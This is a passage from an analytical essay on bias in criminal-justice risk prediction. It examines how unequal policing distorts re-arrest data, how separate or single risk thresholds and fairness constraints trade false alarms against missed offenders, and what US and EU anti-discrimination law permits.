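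### New measurements

A better outcome label would help more than a better correction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for a small sample when measuring it for everyone costs too much. The sample might be too small to train a model but large enough to show which inputs help. When even a small sample is impossible, they suggest simulating the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for the felony arrests.

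Another option is to predict something that police do not record. *Man and machine* places more confidence in studies of outcomes such as missed court dates or broken parole conditions. Missed court dates are a sensible choice, since the court itself records who turned up. Parole violations are much less convincing, because officers have to notice a violation and decide to report it. Neither outcome helps a judge who wants to predict violence.

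New inputs could also come from outside police records. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to analyse language exchanges among residents of low-security correctional facilities. These text measures strongly predicted recidivism, and the facilities had few other facts that did. The paper also shows how to remove bias from the results by combining easily collected AI measurements of many people with a small, accurate sample. Researchers could use the same method to combine re-arrest records for many people with more accurate data from confidential interviews with a small sample.

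The text measures exist only because the facilities keep records of what residents write or say to each other. Using such measures for people awaiting trial would mean monitoring their conversations, and the people monitored would mostly be those whom police already watch most. If some neighbourhoods provided more text than others, the monitoring would also add a new difference in how closely neighbourhoods are watched.

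Pollanen's objection to more invasive data collection applies to monitoring of this kind. The likely gain in predicting violence is also modest, because removing the effect of unequal policing would at best make flags as reliable for the more-policed group as for everyone else. Even those flags are far too weak to be right half the time when violence is rare.

This objection applies mainly to new facts about individuals. Patrol logs and charging records describe what officers do, and an anonymous survey can estimate detection rates without adding anything to anyone's file. Interviews to check a risk score are more sensitive, because researchers have to link each person's answers to a score. They would then hold a list of people who had admitted to crimes that police don't know about, and few people would answer honestly unless police and prosecutors could never obtain the list.

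## What can separate thresholds for each group achieve?

Recalibrating each group separately has the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. This would be the easiest repair, since a court could keep its instrument and its records and change only the score at which it acts. Pollanen argues that no threshold adjustment can recover the signal that unequal surveillance removes from the records. That is correct, because a threshold divides a ranking in two and can't improve it. But separate thresholds can do quite a lot for other goals a court may have, such as flagging fewer people wrongly or holding everyone to the same standard of risk.

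### Equalising false alarms

An earlier paper, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025), makes a stronger claim. It studies systems that check each person against many attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and flag anyone who matches at least a set number of them. Innocent people match some attributes by chance. If each of k attributes has a small chance p of matching, the number of chance matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with an average of λ = k × p.

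In one example, two areas have 100,000 people each, and the system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone with three or more matches. The chance of a match on each attribute is 0.5% in the first area and 2% in the second, where surveillance is heavier. Innocent people average 0.5 matches by chance in the first area and 2 in the second. The system flags 1.4% of them in the first area (about 1,400 people) and 32% in the second (about 32,300). A fourfold difference in exposure produces a 22-fold difference in false alarms.

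Pollanen concludes that adjusting thresholds cannot remedy this, which is true if both areas must share one cut-off. Raising the shared cut-off from three matches to six would sharply reduce false alarms, to about 1,660 in the second area and one or two in the first, but the ratio between the areas would grow to more than 1,000. Pollanen found the same tendency in US census data, where a subgroup with 2% of the people accounted for 17% of the false alarms at a cut-off of eight.

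Separate cut-offs give a different result. These are the false alarm rates in the second area, calculated from the same formula:

| Cut-off in the heavily watched area | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% |

With a cut-off of six matches in the second area and three in the first, the rates are nearly equal, at 1.7% and 1.4%. Pollanen later concedes that group-specific cut-offs might equalise the rates, but only by "encoding exposure inequality directly". This is hardly an objection, because any correction for unequal exposure has to take account of it. Six matches in the second area are about as unusual for an innocent person as three in the first.

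A better objection is that the correction goes out of date. Suppose the system grows from 100 attributes to 200, with the same chance of a match on each. The average number of matches doubles to 1 in the first area and 4 in the second, so the cut-offs of three and six now flag 8% of innocent people in the first area and 21% in the second. Someone would have to reset both cut-offs every time the system added attributes.

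The model also leaves out the main drawback, missed offenders. It assumes everyone is innocent, so it can measure only false alarms. Pollanen adds a simple formula in which recall falls exponentially once the cut-off exceeds the average number of matches for a real target, but does not estimate how fast it falls.

As a rough illustration, suppose a real target has five matches on average in either area, again Poisson-distributed. The system would catch 88% of targets at a cut-off of three and 38% at a cut-off of six. If targets in the heavily watched area also pick up the 1.5 extra chance matches that other people there do, the cut-off of six would catch 63%. So the share of targets missed in order to equalise false alarms depends on how much surveillance adds to offenders' records, and the assumption about that amount is also the weakest one behind the surveillance ceiling.

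### What a higher cut-off costs

A version of Pollanen's ten-marker example lets us count both kinds of error. The figures here are new calculations, not Pollanen's. Each marker appears on the records of 70% of future offenders in both groups, 15% of non-offenders in the less-policed group and 35% of non-offenders in the more-policed group. In each group, 3% of people go on to offend. The tool initially flags anyone with at least seven markers.

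If the markers are independent, the tool flags 65% of future offenders in each group. Its precision is 99% in the less-policed group and 44% in the more-policed one. Raising the cut-off to eight in the more-policed group increases precision there from 44% to 71% but reduces recall from 65% to 38%.

Among 10,000 people in the more-policed group, 300 are future offenders. At a cut-off of seven, the tool flags 195 of them and 252 others. At eight, it flags 115 of them and 47 others. The higher cut-off wrongly flags about 205 fewer people but misses another 80 future offenders. That trade looks much better if a flag leads to jail than if it leads to a weekly phone call.

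Real markers overlap, and this changes the result. The next table gives the markers a correlation of 0.2 using a beta-binomial distribution, in which each person has their own underlying chance of picking up markers and that chance varies from person to person. (Pollanen's own version, with slightly different inputs, gave precision of 64% and 11%.)

| Cut-off | Recall, either group | Precision, less-policed group | Precision, more-policed group |
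|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 63% | 43% | 12% |
| 8 | 49% | 56% | 16% |
| 9 | 34% | 71% | 23% |
| 10 | 17% | 85% | 34% |

No cut-off now gives the more-policed group the 43% precision that the less-policed group has at seven markers. Even if the tool flags only people with all ten markers, just 34% of those flagged go on to offend, and the tool misses five out of six future offenders.

Separate thresholds can still equalise false positive rates. With a threshold of seven markers, the tool flags 2.6% of non-offenders in the less-policed group. To match that rate in the more-policed group, a court would have to flag everyone with ten markers and about 62% of those with nine, chosen by lottery. Recall would then be 27% in the more-policed group, compared with 63% in the less-policed group, and precision would be 24%, compared with 43%. With equal false positive rates, the more-policed group therefore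 has less accurate flags and more undetected violence. If the victims of that violence mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, part of the harm falls there too.

### The case for a single threshold

The best-known argument against separate thresholds comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They score a detention rule by the violent crime it prevents minus a cost for each person it detains. If p is a person's chance of committing a violent crime and c is the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented, then

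net benefit of detaining that person = p − c.

Detaining someone is worthwhile exactly when their risk p is greater than c. This condition doesn't depend on the person's group, so the best rule is a single risk threshold for everyone. Any other rule detains some people while releasing others who are at higher risk of committing crimes, and detaining the higher-risk people instead would prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail.

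Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that if a court requires equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across groups, the best rule sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, worked out how far each threshold has to move. If two groups start with a shared threshold of 50%, equalizing their flag rates means raising the threshold for the group flagged more often and lowering it for the other, each by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. For example, if the group flagged more often is a fifth of the population and its threshold rises to 60%, the other group's falls to 47.5%. For a given set of risk estimates, no other method of meeting the same constraint makes fewer errors.

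To measure the loss from these constraints, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the COMPAS data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent re-arrest within two years without using race, and had each rule detain 30% of defendants. The table compares three constrained rules with a single threshold.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
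|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, since it detains Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants (40% compared with 18%). Among people who had no violent re-arrest, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

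Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that gaps like these can appear even if two groups have the same average risk, as long as risk is more spread out in one of them. This matters for unequal policing because better records spread out risk estimates. In the correlated example, people with ten markers have an 85% chance of violence in the less-policed group, compared with 34% in the more-policed group. If a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%, it detains people with nine or more markers in the less-policed group and nobody in the more-policed one.

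At a standard of 6%, the cut-offs are five and seven markers. The court then wrongly flags 8.9% of non-offenders in the less-policed group and 14.3% in the more-policed group, and it catches 83% and 63% of future offenders, respectively. So a single threshold does not consistently favour either group. If it is high, poor records protect people from being flagged, and if it is low, they cause many harmless people to be flagged.

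### One threshold on what?

The argument for a single threshold applies to risk rather than points. In the earlier example with independent markers, seven markers mean a 98% chance of violence in the less-policed group but a 28% chance in the more-policed group. A court that wanted to detain people whose risk was at least 25% would need a cut-off of five markers in the less-policed group and seven in the more-policed group. If it used seven for both, it would release people in the less-policed group who were as dangerous as those it detained in the other.

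The argument of Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore supports separate cut-offs when the same point score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. Some jurisdictions already do something similar for sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains that women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Wisconsin has turned to separate tools for women and men.

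In the Broward County data, adding race to the model did not improve its AUC. This is weak evidence that the markers meant much the same for both races, because adding race to a standard logistic regression shifts everyone in a group by a fixed amount but does not let the weight of each marker differ by race. The test also uses re-arrest as the outcome, and re-arrest depends partly on policing.

### When the risk estimates are wrong

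This argument depends on p being the true chance of violence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that label distortion could make white defendants look safer than they are.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that re-offending leads to arrest 20% of the time in the less-policed group and 50% of the time in the more-policed group. If a court detains everyone with at least a 10% chance of re-arrest, it detains people in the less-policed group when their chance of re-offending is at least 50%, and people in the more-policed group when it is at least 20%. To use a 40% chance of re-offending as the threshold for both groups, the court would have to set the re-arrest threshold at 8% for the less-policed group and 20% for the more-policed group.

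Separate thresholds can correct for differences in how often each group's crimes lead to arrest, instead of trading one kind of error for another. This requires reliable detection rates, though. For violence, Black offenders may be less likely to be arrested than white offenders, as they were for robbery in the incident data from 16 states. Correcting for that would lower the re-arrest threshold for Black defendants, which supporters of separate thresholds probably don't intend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think unequal detection is a smaller problem for serious crime, for the same reason that Skeem and Lowenkamp gave.

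Risk scores can be accurate on average for each group and still lead to unequal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups in which 20% of people re-offend. A court uses full records to rate Black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40% risk, but ignores white defendants' records and rates them all at 20%. Both sets of scores are accurate on average. With a threshold of 30%, the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. The discrimination in this example is deliberate, but uninformative records have the same effect. With a threshold of 15%, the court would instead detain everyone in the group with poor records, including people it would have released had it known more about them.

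Thresholds set to equalise error rates can also go wrong because courts see outcomes only for people they release. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied data in which a past policy decided who was included. They proved that, under certain conditions, thresholds adjusted to be fair on those data remain unfair to the group that the policy treated more harshly.

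Suppose each of two groups of defendants has 1,000 people who would not offend, of whom 100 score 9 or 10, 100 score 8 and the rest score lower. Judges used to release everyone in the first group, but in the second they detained everyone who scored 9 or 10. A developer now wants to flag about 10% of non-offenders in each group. In the first group, a cut-off of 9 does this. In the second, the data contain only the 900 people whom judges released, and a cut-off of 8 flags 100 of them, or 11%. The rule looks fair in these data, but when applied to all defendants, it flags 10% of non-offenders in the first group and 20% in the second.

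Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in a simulation of loan applications, where the adjusted threshold was always harsher on the disadvantaged group than the threshold based on complete data. They report the same problem in records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. They propose giving more weight to the kinds of people missing from the data, which requires a benchmark sample of the whole population. In the example above, someone would have to know both how many people in the second group score 9 or 10 and how those people behave when released.

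### How much accuracy do separate thresholds cost?

The 7–9% increases in violent crime are larger than the costs that some other researchers have found. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested separate thresholds in four programmes that offer help to a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of being booked into jail.
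- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the apartment buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out.
- The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, to pick 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded.

In every case, the most accurate models had unequal recall across groups. In Johnson County, they selected a 40–100% larger share of the white people who later went to jail than of the Black people who did. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group so that recall was equal and the total number of people selected stayed the same. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later period.

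The gap in recall between Black and white people almost disappeared in Johnson County, and precision in all four settings changed by less than one percentage point. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). A non-significant result from a few time periods does not rule out a loss of precision, but the estimated changes are tiny. In a first test on Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tried.

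The loss of accuracy is probably small because separate thresholds change decisions only for people near the margin. If the last person selected from one group has a 52% chance of needing help, and the next person in line from the other group has a 50% chance, swapping them barely reduces accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss will be larger when a programme selects a bigger share of people, and when the available data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group. The first condition may help explain the Broward County results, where the rules detained 30% of defendants, and the second describes the surveillance ceiling.

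Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) analysed the second condition mathematically in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*. If decision makers can identify high-risk people much better in one group than in another, selecting the people with the highest scores will fill almost all the places from the first group. Requiring equal recall can then force them to give most of the places to the group they know least about, and the loss of accuracy has no upper limit.

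The correlated ten-marker example shows a moderate version of this. Suppose each group has 10,000 people and a court will detain 200 in total. If it detains the people with the highest risk, all 200 come from the less-policed group, and about 123 of them are future offenders. If it requires equal recall, it detains about 57 people from the less-policed group and 143 from the more-policed group, and only about 96 are future offenders, a drop of about 22%. When the court detains about 2,000 people, the drop is only about 5%, so in this example the proportional loss is greater when the court can detain fewer people.

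Equal recall also has different consequences when predictions are used to jail people than when they are used to offer support. Rodolfa and colleagues chose it because everyone who needs help should have the same chance of getting it. They say that false positives matter more in punitive uses such as bail. In the example, equal recall sends more people from the more-policed group to jail, most of them wrongly, which a court worried about unequal policing is unlikely to want.

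Like most others in this field, these studies also rely on outcomes that depend partly on the police. In Johnson County, the outcome is a jail booking. With the separate thresholds, the programme anticipated the same share of each group's recorded bookings, but nobody knows whether it was equally likely to reach people with the same needs in each group.

### What US law allows

If thresholds depend on race, a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same estimated risk, or the reverse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected this to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to government decisions. This test requires the government to have a compelling reason to use race and to use it as narrowly as possible. According to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), the government must also have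 exhausted the race-neutral options.

Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, proposed race-conscious sentencing scores modelled on affirmative action in university admissions. The Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in admissions in 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes an algorithm that favours a disadvantaged group in this way as likely to be illegal in the United States.

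In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court ruled against a Louisiana voting map that included a second majority-Black district. The majority opinion, excerpted in Congressional Digest's *Louisiana v. Callais*, holds that the Constitution almost never permits a state to discriminate by race, and that earlier cases recognised only two compelling interests that could justify it. National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* explains that one of these is remedying specific, identified instances of past illegal discrimination.

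*Callais* is about voting districts, so applying it to risk scores is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Voting cases have been more lenient than others in one respect, because strict scrutiny applied only if race was the predominant factor in drawing a map, whereas a race-specific threshold openly uses each defendant's race. To defend such a threshold, a state would probably need to prove that particular police departments had acted illegally and show that the threshold corrected for those departments' records. General statistics showing that police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely would almost certainly not be enough.

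Developers may have more freedom when they choose between models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that comparing the racial impact of several models and picking the one with the smallest gap does not make any individual's treatment depend on race. That argument mainly concerns private companies under civil rights statutes and predates *Callais*, so a state court system, which is bound by the Equal Protection Clause, has less reason to rely on it.

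### What European law allows

European Union law allows some "positive action" in favour of disadvantaged groups but restricts automatic preferences. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares group-specific thresholds to quotas and concludes that courts are unlikely to uphold methods that require treating groups differently. It cites *Abrahamsson*, a case about preferring women for Swedish university posts.

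The EU's Court of Justice has accepted a softer kind of preference. In *Marschall*, it allowed a rule giving women priority in promotion because the rule had a saving clause. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a woman did not get priority if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. By analogy, a group-specific threshold might be easier to defend if a judge reviewed each case and could depart from it. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* also suggests that such systems could be easier to justify in the EU than in the United States. Both court cases concern jobs and sex, though, so they offer limited guidance on detention and race.

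### Thresholds based on exposure instead of race

A court could set different cut-offs depending on how heavily police patrolled the area where a person's record built up. This would fit the problem better than setting them by race, since some Black defendants come from lightly patrolled areas and some white defendants from heavily patrolled ones. It would also avoid classifying anyone by race, which should make it much easier to defend in the United States, although a judge might still ask whether the state had chosen the areas as a stand-in for race.

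Separate thresholds would still trade missed offenders for false alarms, as in the ten-marker example. Two people with identical records would also get different decisions because of where they had lived. Courts would need patrol data and an outcome measure that does not depend on the same patrols.

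## Can fairness constraints repair the damage, and at what cost?

Developers can apply a fairness constraint without patrol data or a measure of new offences that doesn't depend on the police, both of which courts rarely have. They choose a statistic, such as the share of people flagged, and accept only models that make it equal, or nearly equal, across groups. In practice this usually means setting a separate threshold for each group to satisfy the constraint, without estimating how unequal policing is. Whether this undoes any of the damage depends on which statistic they equalise and on whether the labels or the inputs are distorted.

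### Three constraints that conflict

Most of the debate concerns these constraints:

- Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds requires the same recall and the same false positive rate in each group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the same recall.
- Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires flags to be right equally often in each group.

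Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool can't usually satisfy all of these at once. Write the base rate as π, recall as s, the false positive rate as q and precision as α. Rearranging the formula for the odds that a flag is right gives

q = π/(1 − π) × (1 − α)/α × s.

If a tool has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody.

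Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the outcome occurs for 20% of one and 40% of the other. In the lower-rate group, the tool flags 240 people and is right about 120 of them. The table shows the results the tool would need in the higher-rate group to satisfy different pairs of requirements.

| | People flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rate group | 240 | 60% | 15% | 50% |
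| Higher-rate group, equalised odds | 330 | 60% | 15% | 73% |
| Higher-rate group, equal precision and recall | 480 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Higher-rate group, equal precision and demographic parity | 240 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict when base rates differ between groups. A useful tool is more likely to flag people who will have the outcome than people who won't, so if its error rates are equal across groups, it flags a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Both criteria can hold only if the flags are no better than chance.

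The conflict appears even when the groups behave identically, provided that police arrest them at different rates. Suppose 40% of each group re-offend, and re-offending leads to arrest 20% of the time in the less-policed group and 50% of the time in the more-policed group. The tool flags 60% of re-offenders and 20% of other people in both groups, so it satisfies every constraint above. Measured by re-arrest, it does not:

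| | Re-offending, either group | Re-arrest, less policed | Re-arrest, more policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| Precision | 67% | 13% | 33% |

On the arrest data, flags look two and a half times as reliable in the more-policed group. If a court ordered the developer to equalise precision on that data, the developer would have to flag fewer people in the less-policed group or more in the more-policed one, which would make a fair tool unfair.

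### Which constraints survive a distorted label?

In that table, the share flagged and recall are still equal when re-arrest replaces re-offending, but precision and the false positive rate are not. Liao and Naghizadeh proved a general version for datasets that wrongly record some people with the outcome as not having it. A rule that satisfies demographic parity or equal recall on the mislabelled data also satisfies it on the true outcomes. A rule that equalises false positive rates on the mislabelled data does not equalise the true rates, because the data count undetected re-offenders as non-offenders.

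When a dataset instead records some people as having an outcome they didn't have, as with wrongful arrests, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold, but equal recall does not. Only demographic parity holds under both this error and hidden cases. But when few people in a group have the outcome, hidden cases shift the thresholds more under demographic parity than under equal recall, so the decisions lose more of their value.

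Liao and Naghizadeh also found that under a fairness constraint, hidden cases change the thresholds in both groups, not only in the group with bad data. This can help. In an experiment on US credit scores, the researchers lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Even fairly small errors would have led an unconstrained lender to refuse every Black applicant, and each of the constraints prevented this.

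The proof for equal recall relies on police missing re-offenders at random within each group. If police watch people with long records more closely, and do this more in one group than the other, equal recall on re-arrest no longer guarantees equal recall on re-offending.

### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Keeping a constraint intact is less ambitious than repairing a model's errors. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a constraint can make a model more accurate when its training data are wrong. Their model works as follows:

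- Each group has a best possible rule, and the two rules flag the same share of their groups.
- Each rule is wrong about any given person with the same probability η, which is below a half. The true base rates are therefore equal.
- One group's data are correct. In the other group, which makes up a share r of the population, some records are missing, and each remaining person with the outcome has a probability ν of being recorded as not having it.
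- A learner with unlimited data picks the pair of rules that makes the fewest errors on these damaged data.

In their loan and hiring examples, the disadvantaged group has the hidden successes, whereas with re-arrest as the label, the less-policed group has the hidden re-offenders.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the best rules flag 300 of them and are wrong about 20% of people. Then 240 of the 300 flagged people re-offend, and so do 140 of the other 700. Police catch every re-offender in the more-policed group but only half of them in the less-policed group. These are the errors the learner would count:

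| Rule | More policed | Less policed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Best rule in the more-policed group, no flags in the other | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| No flags in either group | 380 | 190 | 570 |

Without a constraint, the learner flags nobody in the less-policed group, because that gives the fewest recorded errors overall. It actually makes 380 errors there, almost twice the 200 that the best rule would make. Equal opportunity rules this out, since recall would be 63% in one group and zero in the other. The learner must then treat the groups alike, and using the best rule in both gives fewer errors than flagging nobody in either.

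Blum and Stangl proved that equal opportunity recovers the best rule whenever two conditions hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here β₊ is the share of people with the outcome whose records remain in the data, and β₋ is the same share for people without the outcome. If the first condition fails, flagging nobody looks better than the best rule. If the second fails, flagging everybody looks better. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7, so both conditions hold.

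If the group with bad data is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the conditions hold no matter how bad the data are. But the less-policed group is often the larger one. If it made up 60% of people in the example and police missed 80% of its re-offenders, the first condition would fail, and the constrained learner would flag nobody in either group.

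Blum and Stangl found that other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalised odds fails when re-offenders are mislabelled as non-re-offenders, because they distort the false positive rate. Demographic parity fails when records are missing, as happens when judges detain the people most likely to re-offend. If half of a group would re-offend and half of those people are missing from the data, even a perfect rule flags only a third of those who remain. Giving more weight to the under-recorded outcome works if records are either missing or mislabelled, but not if both happen.

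### Real police data

Police also miss many re-offenders in the more-policed group. If they catch 50% of re-offenders there and 20% in the less-policed group, then among the people the best rule would flag, 40% in the more-policed group and 16% in the less-policed group are re-arrested. Both rates are below half, so a learner that only minimizes the number of errors would flag nobody, with or without a fairness constraint.

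Courts act on much lower risks than that, which helps. Suppose a court flags everyone whose chance of re-arrest is at least 20%. Without a constraint, it flags 300 people in the more-policed group, whose chance is 40%, and none in the less-policed group, where the highest chance is 16%. If it must keep recall equal, it can only flag more people in one group by also flagging more in the other, so it compares the threshold with the average of the two chances, 28%. That is above 20%, so the court flags the right 300 people in each group. By the same calculation, any threshold between 7% and 28% would lead to the best rule, compared with 10% to 16% without the constraint. The court can apply the constraint without knowing either group's detection rate.

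This is a real repair, but it adds 300 flags in the less-policed group and removes none in the more-policed group, which is perhaps not what critics of unequal policing have in mind.

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also proved that the conditions remain sufficient when the best rule's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a cap. They found two other conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. Those conditions also hold in the example where half the less-policed re-offenders are hidden and nobody is missing from the data.

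A further result drops the assumption that people fall neatly into high and low risk. For any data, it compares the constrained model with one that may decline to predict uncertain cases. Under the same conditions, the two models agree on every case the second one predicts, provided that the second model already has equal recall in the two groups. The guarantee doesn't cover the cases the second model declines to predict. If the cap is 20%, those are all the people whose risk is between 20% and 80%, which includes most defendants when the outcome is re-arrest of any kind.

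Repeated damage is harder to undo. A tool that affects policing can distort the data used to build its successor, and Sharma and Deshpande modelled this as the same kind of bias applied in each round. Suppose the group with bad data is a quarter of the population, the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, and each round can lose up to 10% of that group's records of people without the outcome. Their formula implies that recovery is no longer guaranteed after about 13 rounds.

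The main results also depend on equal true base rates, which arrest data can't confirm. That assumption is often reasonable for drug offences. For violence, the incident data from 16 states suggest that Black offenders' offences may be less likely to lead to arrest, which would make theirs the group with hidden re-offenders instead. Equal recall would still work without anyone having to identify that group, but only if the groups truly re-offend at the same rate.

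### Distorted inputs

A fairness constraint can help correct for re-offenses missing from the training data, but no constraint can do this for distorted inputs. Someone whose re-offense went undetected still has a record that resembles other re-offenders' records, so the model can learn the pattern from people whose outcomes were recorded correctly. If the records don't distinguish harmless people from dangerous ones, there is no pattern to learn.

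The correlated ten-marker example from the discussion of thresholds illustrates what each constraint does. Each group has 10,000 people, including 300 future offenders, but non-offenders in the more-policed group have more markers than those in the other group.

| Constraint | Less policed: future offenders flagged | Less policed: others flagged | More policed: future offenders flagged | More policed: others flagged |
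|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 189 | 252 | 102 | 341 |
| Equal precision | 249 | 863 | 102 | 341 |
| Equalised odds | 189 | 1,387 | 189 | 1,387 |

With demographic parity, the tool flags about 440 people in each group, but its flags are right 43% of the time in one group and 23% in the other. To equalise precision, the court lowers the less-policed group's threshold until its flags are wrong as often as the other group's, which wrongly flags another 600 people. Equalised odds does even more harm, because the tool can't bring the more-policed group's error rates down to the less-policed group's and has to worsen the less-policed group's to match. The simplest way to do this, adding random errors to the less-policed group's records until they were as poor as the other group's, would cause over 1,100 extra wrong flags and help nobody in the more-policed group.

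The court could apply each constraint at other points, wrongly flagging fewer people and missing more offenders. But none of these points would give the more-policed group better predictions than its own records allow.

Liao and Naghizadeh also found that generally no constraint holds when the inputs contain errors, except when the errors affect only people with one of the two outcomes. If only non-offenders' records are distorted, as in the surveillance ceiling, a rule with equal recall on the distorted data also has equal recall on accurate data. But they assumed that the developer sets the rule on distorted data and uses it on accurate data. Police records are as distorted when a judge reads the score as when the developer built the tool. A developer can therefore meet any constraint exactly and still make poor predictions for one group.

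### Who pays for a constraint?

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that fairness constraints often harm the people they are supposed to protect. The more usual objection is that constraints reduce public safety.

Their main example is diabetes screening. They used age, body mass index and race or ethnicity to estimate the diabetes risk of 18,000 US adults in a national health survey. Screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%. By that standard, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients should be screened. To equalise screening rates at 85%, doctors would have to screen some white patients who are better off without the test, with risks as low as 1%, and turn away some Asian patients who need it, with risks up to about 2.5%.

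Equalising recall does similar damage. With one threshold for everyone, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both figures 0.7%, but only by missing more Asian patients with the disease.

The argument is convincing for screening but applies only partly to detention, where a flag hurts the person flagged and may help others. A constraint that lowers one group's detention rate benefits the members who are released but puts other people at risk, many of whom may live nearby. It can still leave the group as a whole worse off, though not every member loses.

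The diabetes example also depends on a trustworthy label. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained the model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated risk for everyone, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who probably see doctors less often. They could detect this because the survey had given every participant a blood test. Crime has no equivalent test, so the single threshold they recommend carries over any error in the re-arrest data, and a fairness constraint may then move decisions closer to the truth.

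They don't rule out constraints altogether. They simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse. The most efficient way to prevent missed court dates gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents and keeps 730 people out of jail. Splitting the rides equally keeps 710 out, with 135 more Black residents and 155 fewer white residents avoiding jail. Only 19% of the 144 Americans they surveyed preferred the most efficient plan, and the average answer gave 55% of the rides to Black residents. Small losses in efficiency can evidently be worth accepting, and the researchers object to adopting a constraint without examining what would be lost.

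### Is the cost overstated?

The law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that critics of fairness constraints measure the loss of accuracy against the wrong outcome. If re-arrest is a biased measure of re-offending, a model that predicts re-arrest less well may predict re-offending just as well or better. They add that a constraint does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data.

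The argument is logically right, and Blum and Stangl's theorem is a case of it, but the evidence from COMPAS is much weaker. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai started with 60,789 scores from ProPublica's data, or about 20,000 assessments, since COMPAS gives three scores each time. They matched or reweighted Black defendants and others to make them comparable, and estimated that being Black raised the risk score by 12–19%. They say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix include no count of past arrests or convictions, so some of the gap may reflect longer records.

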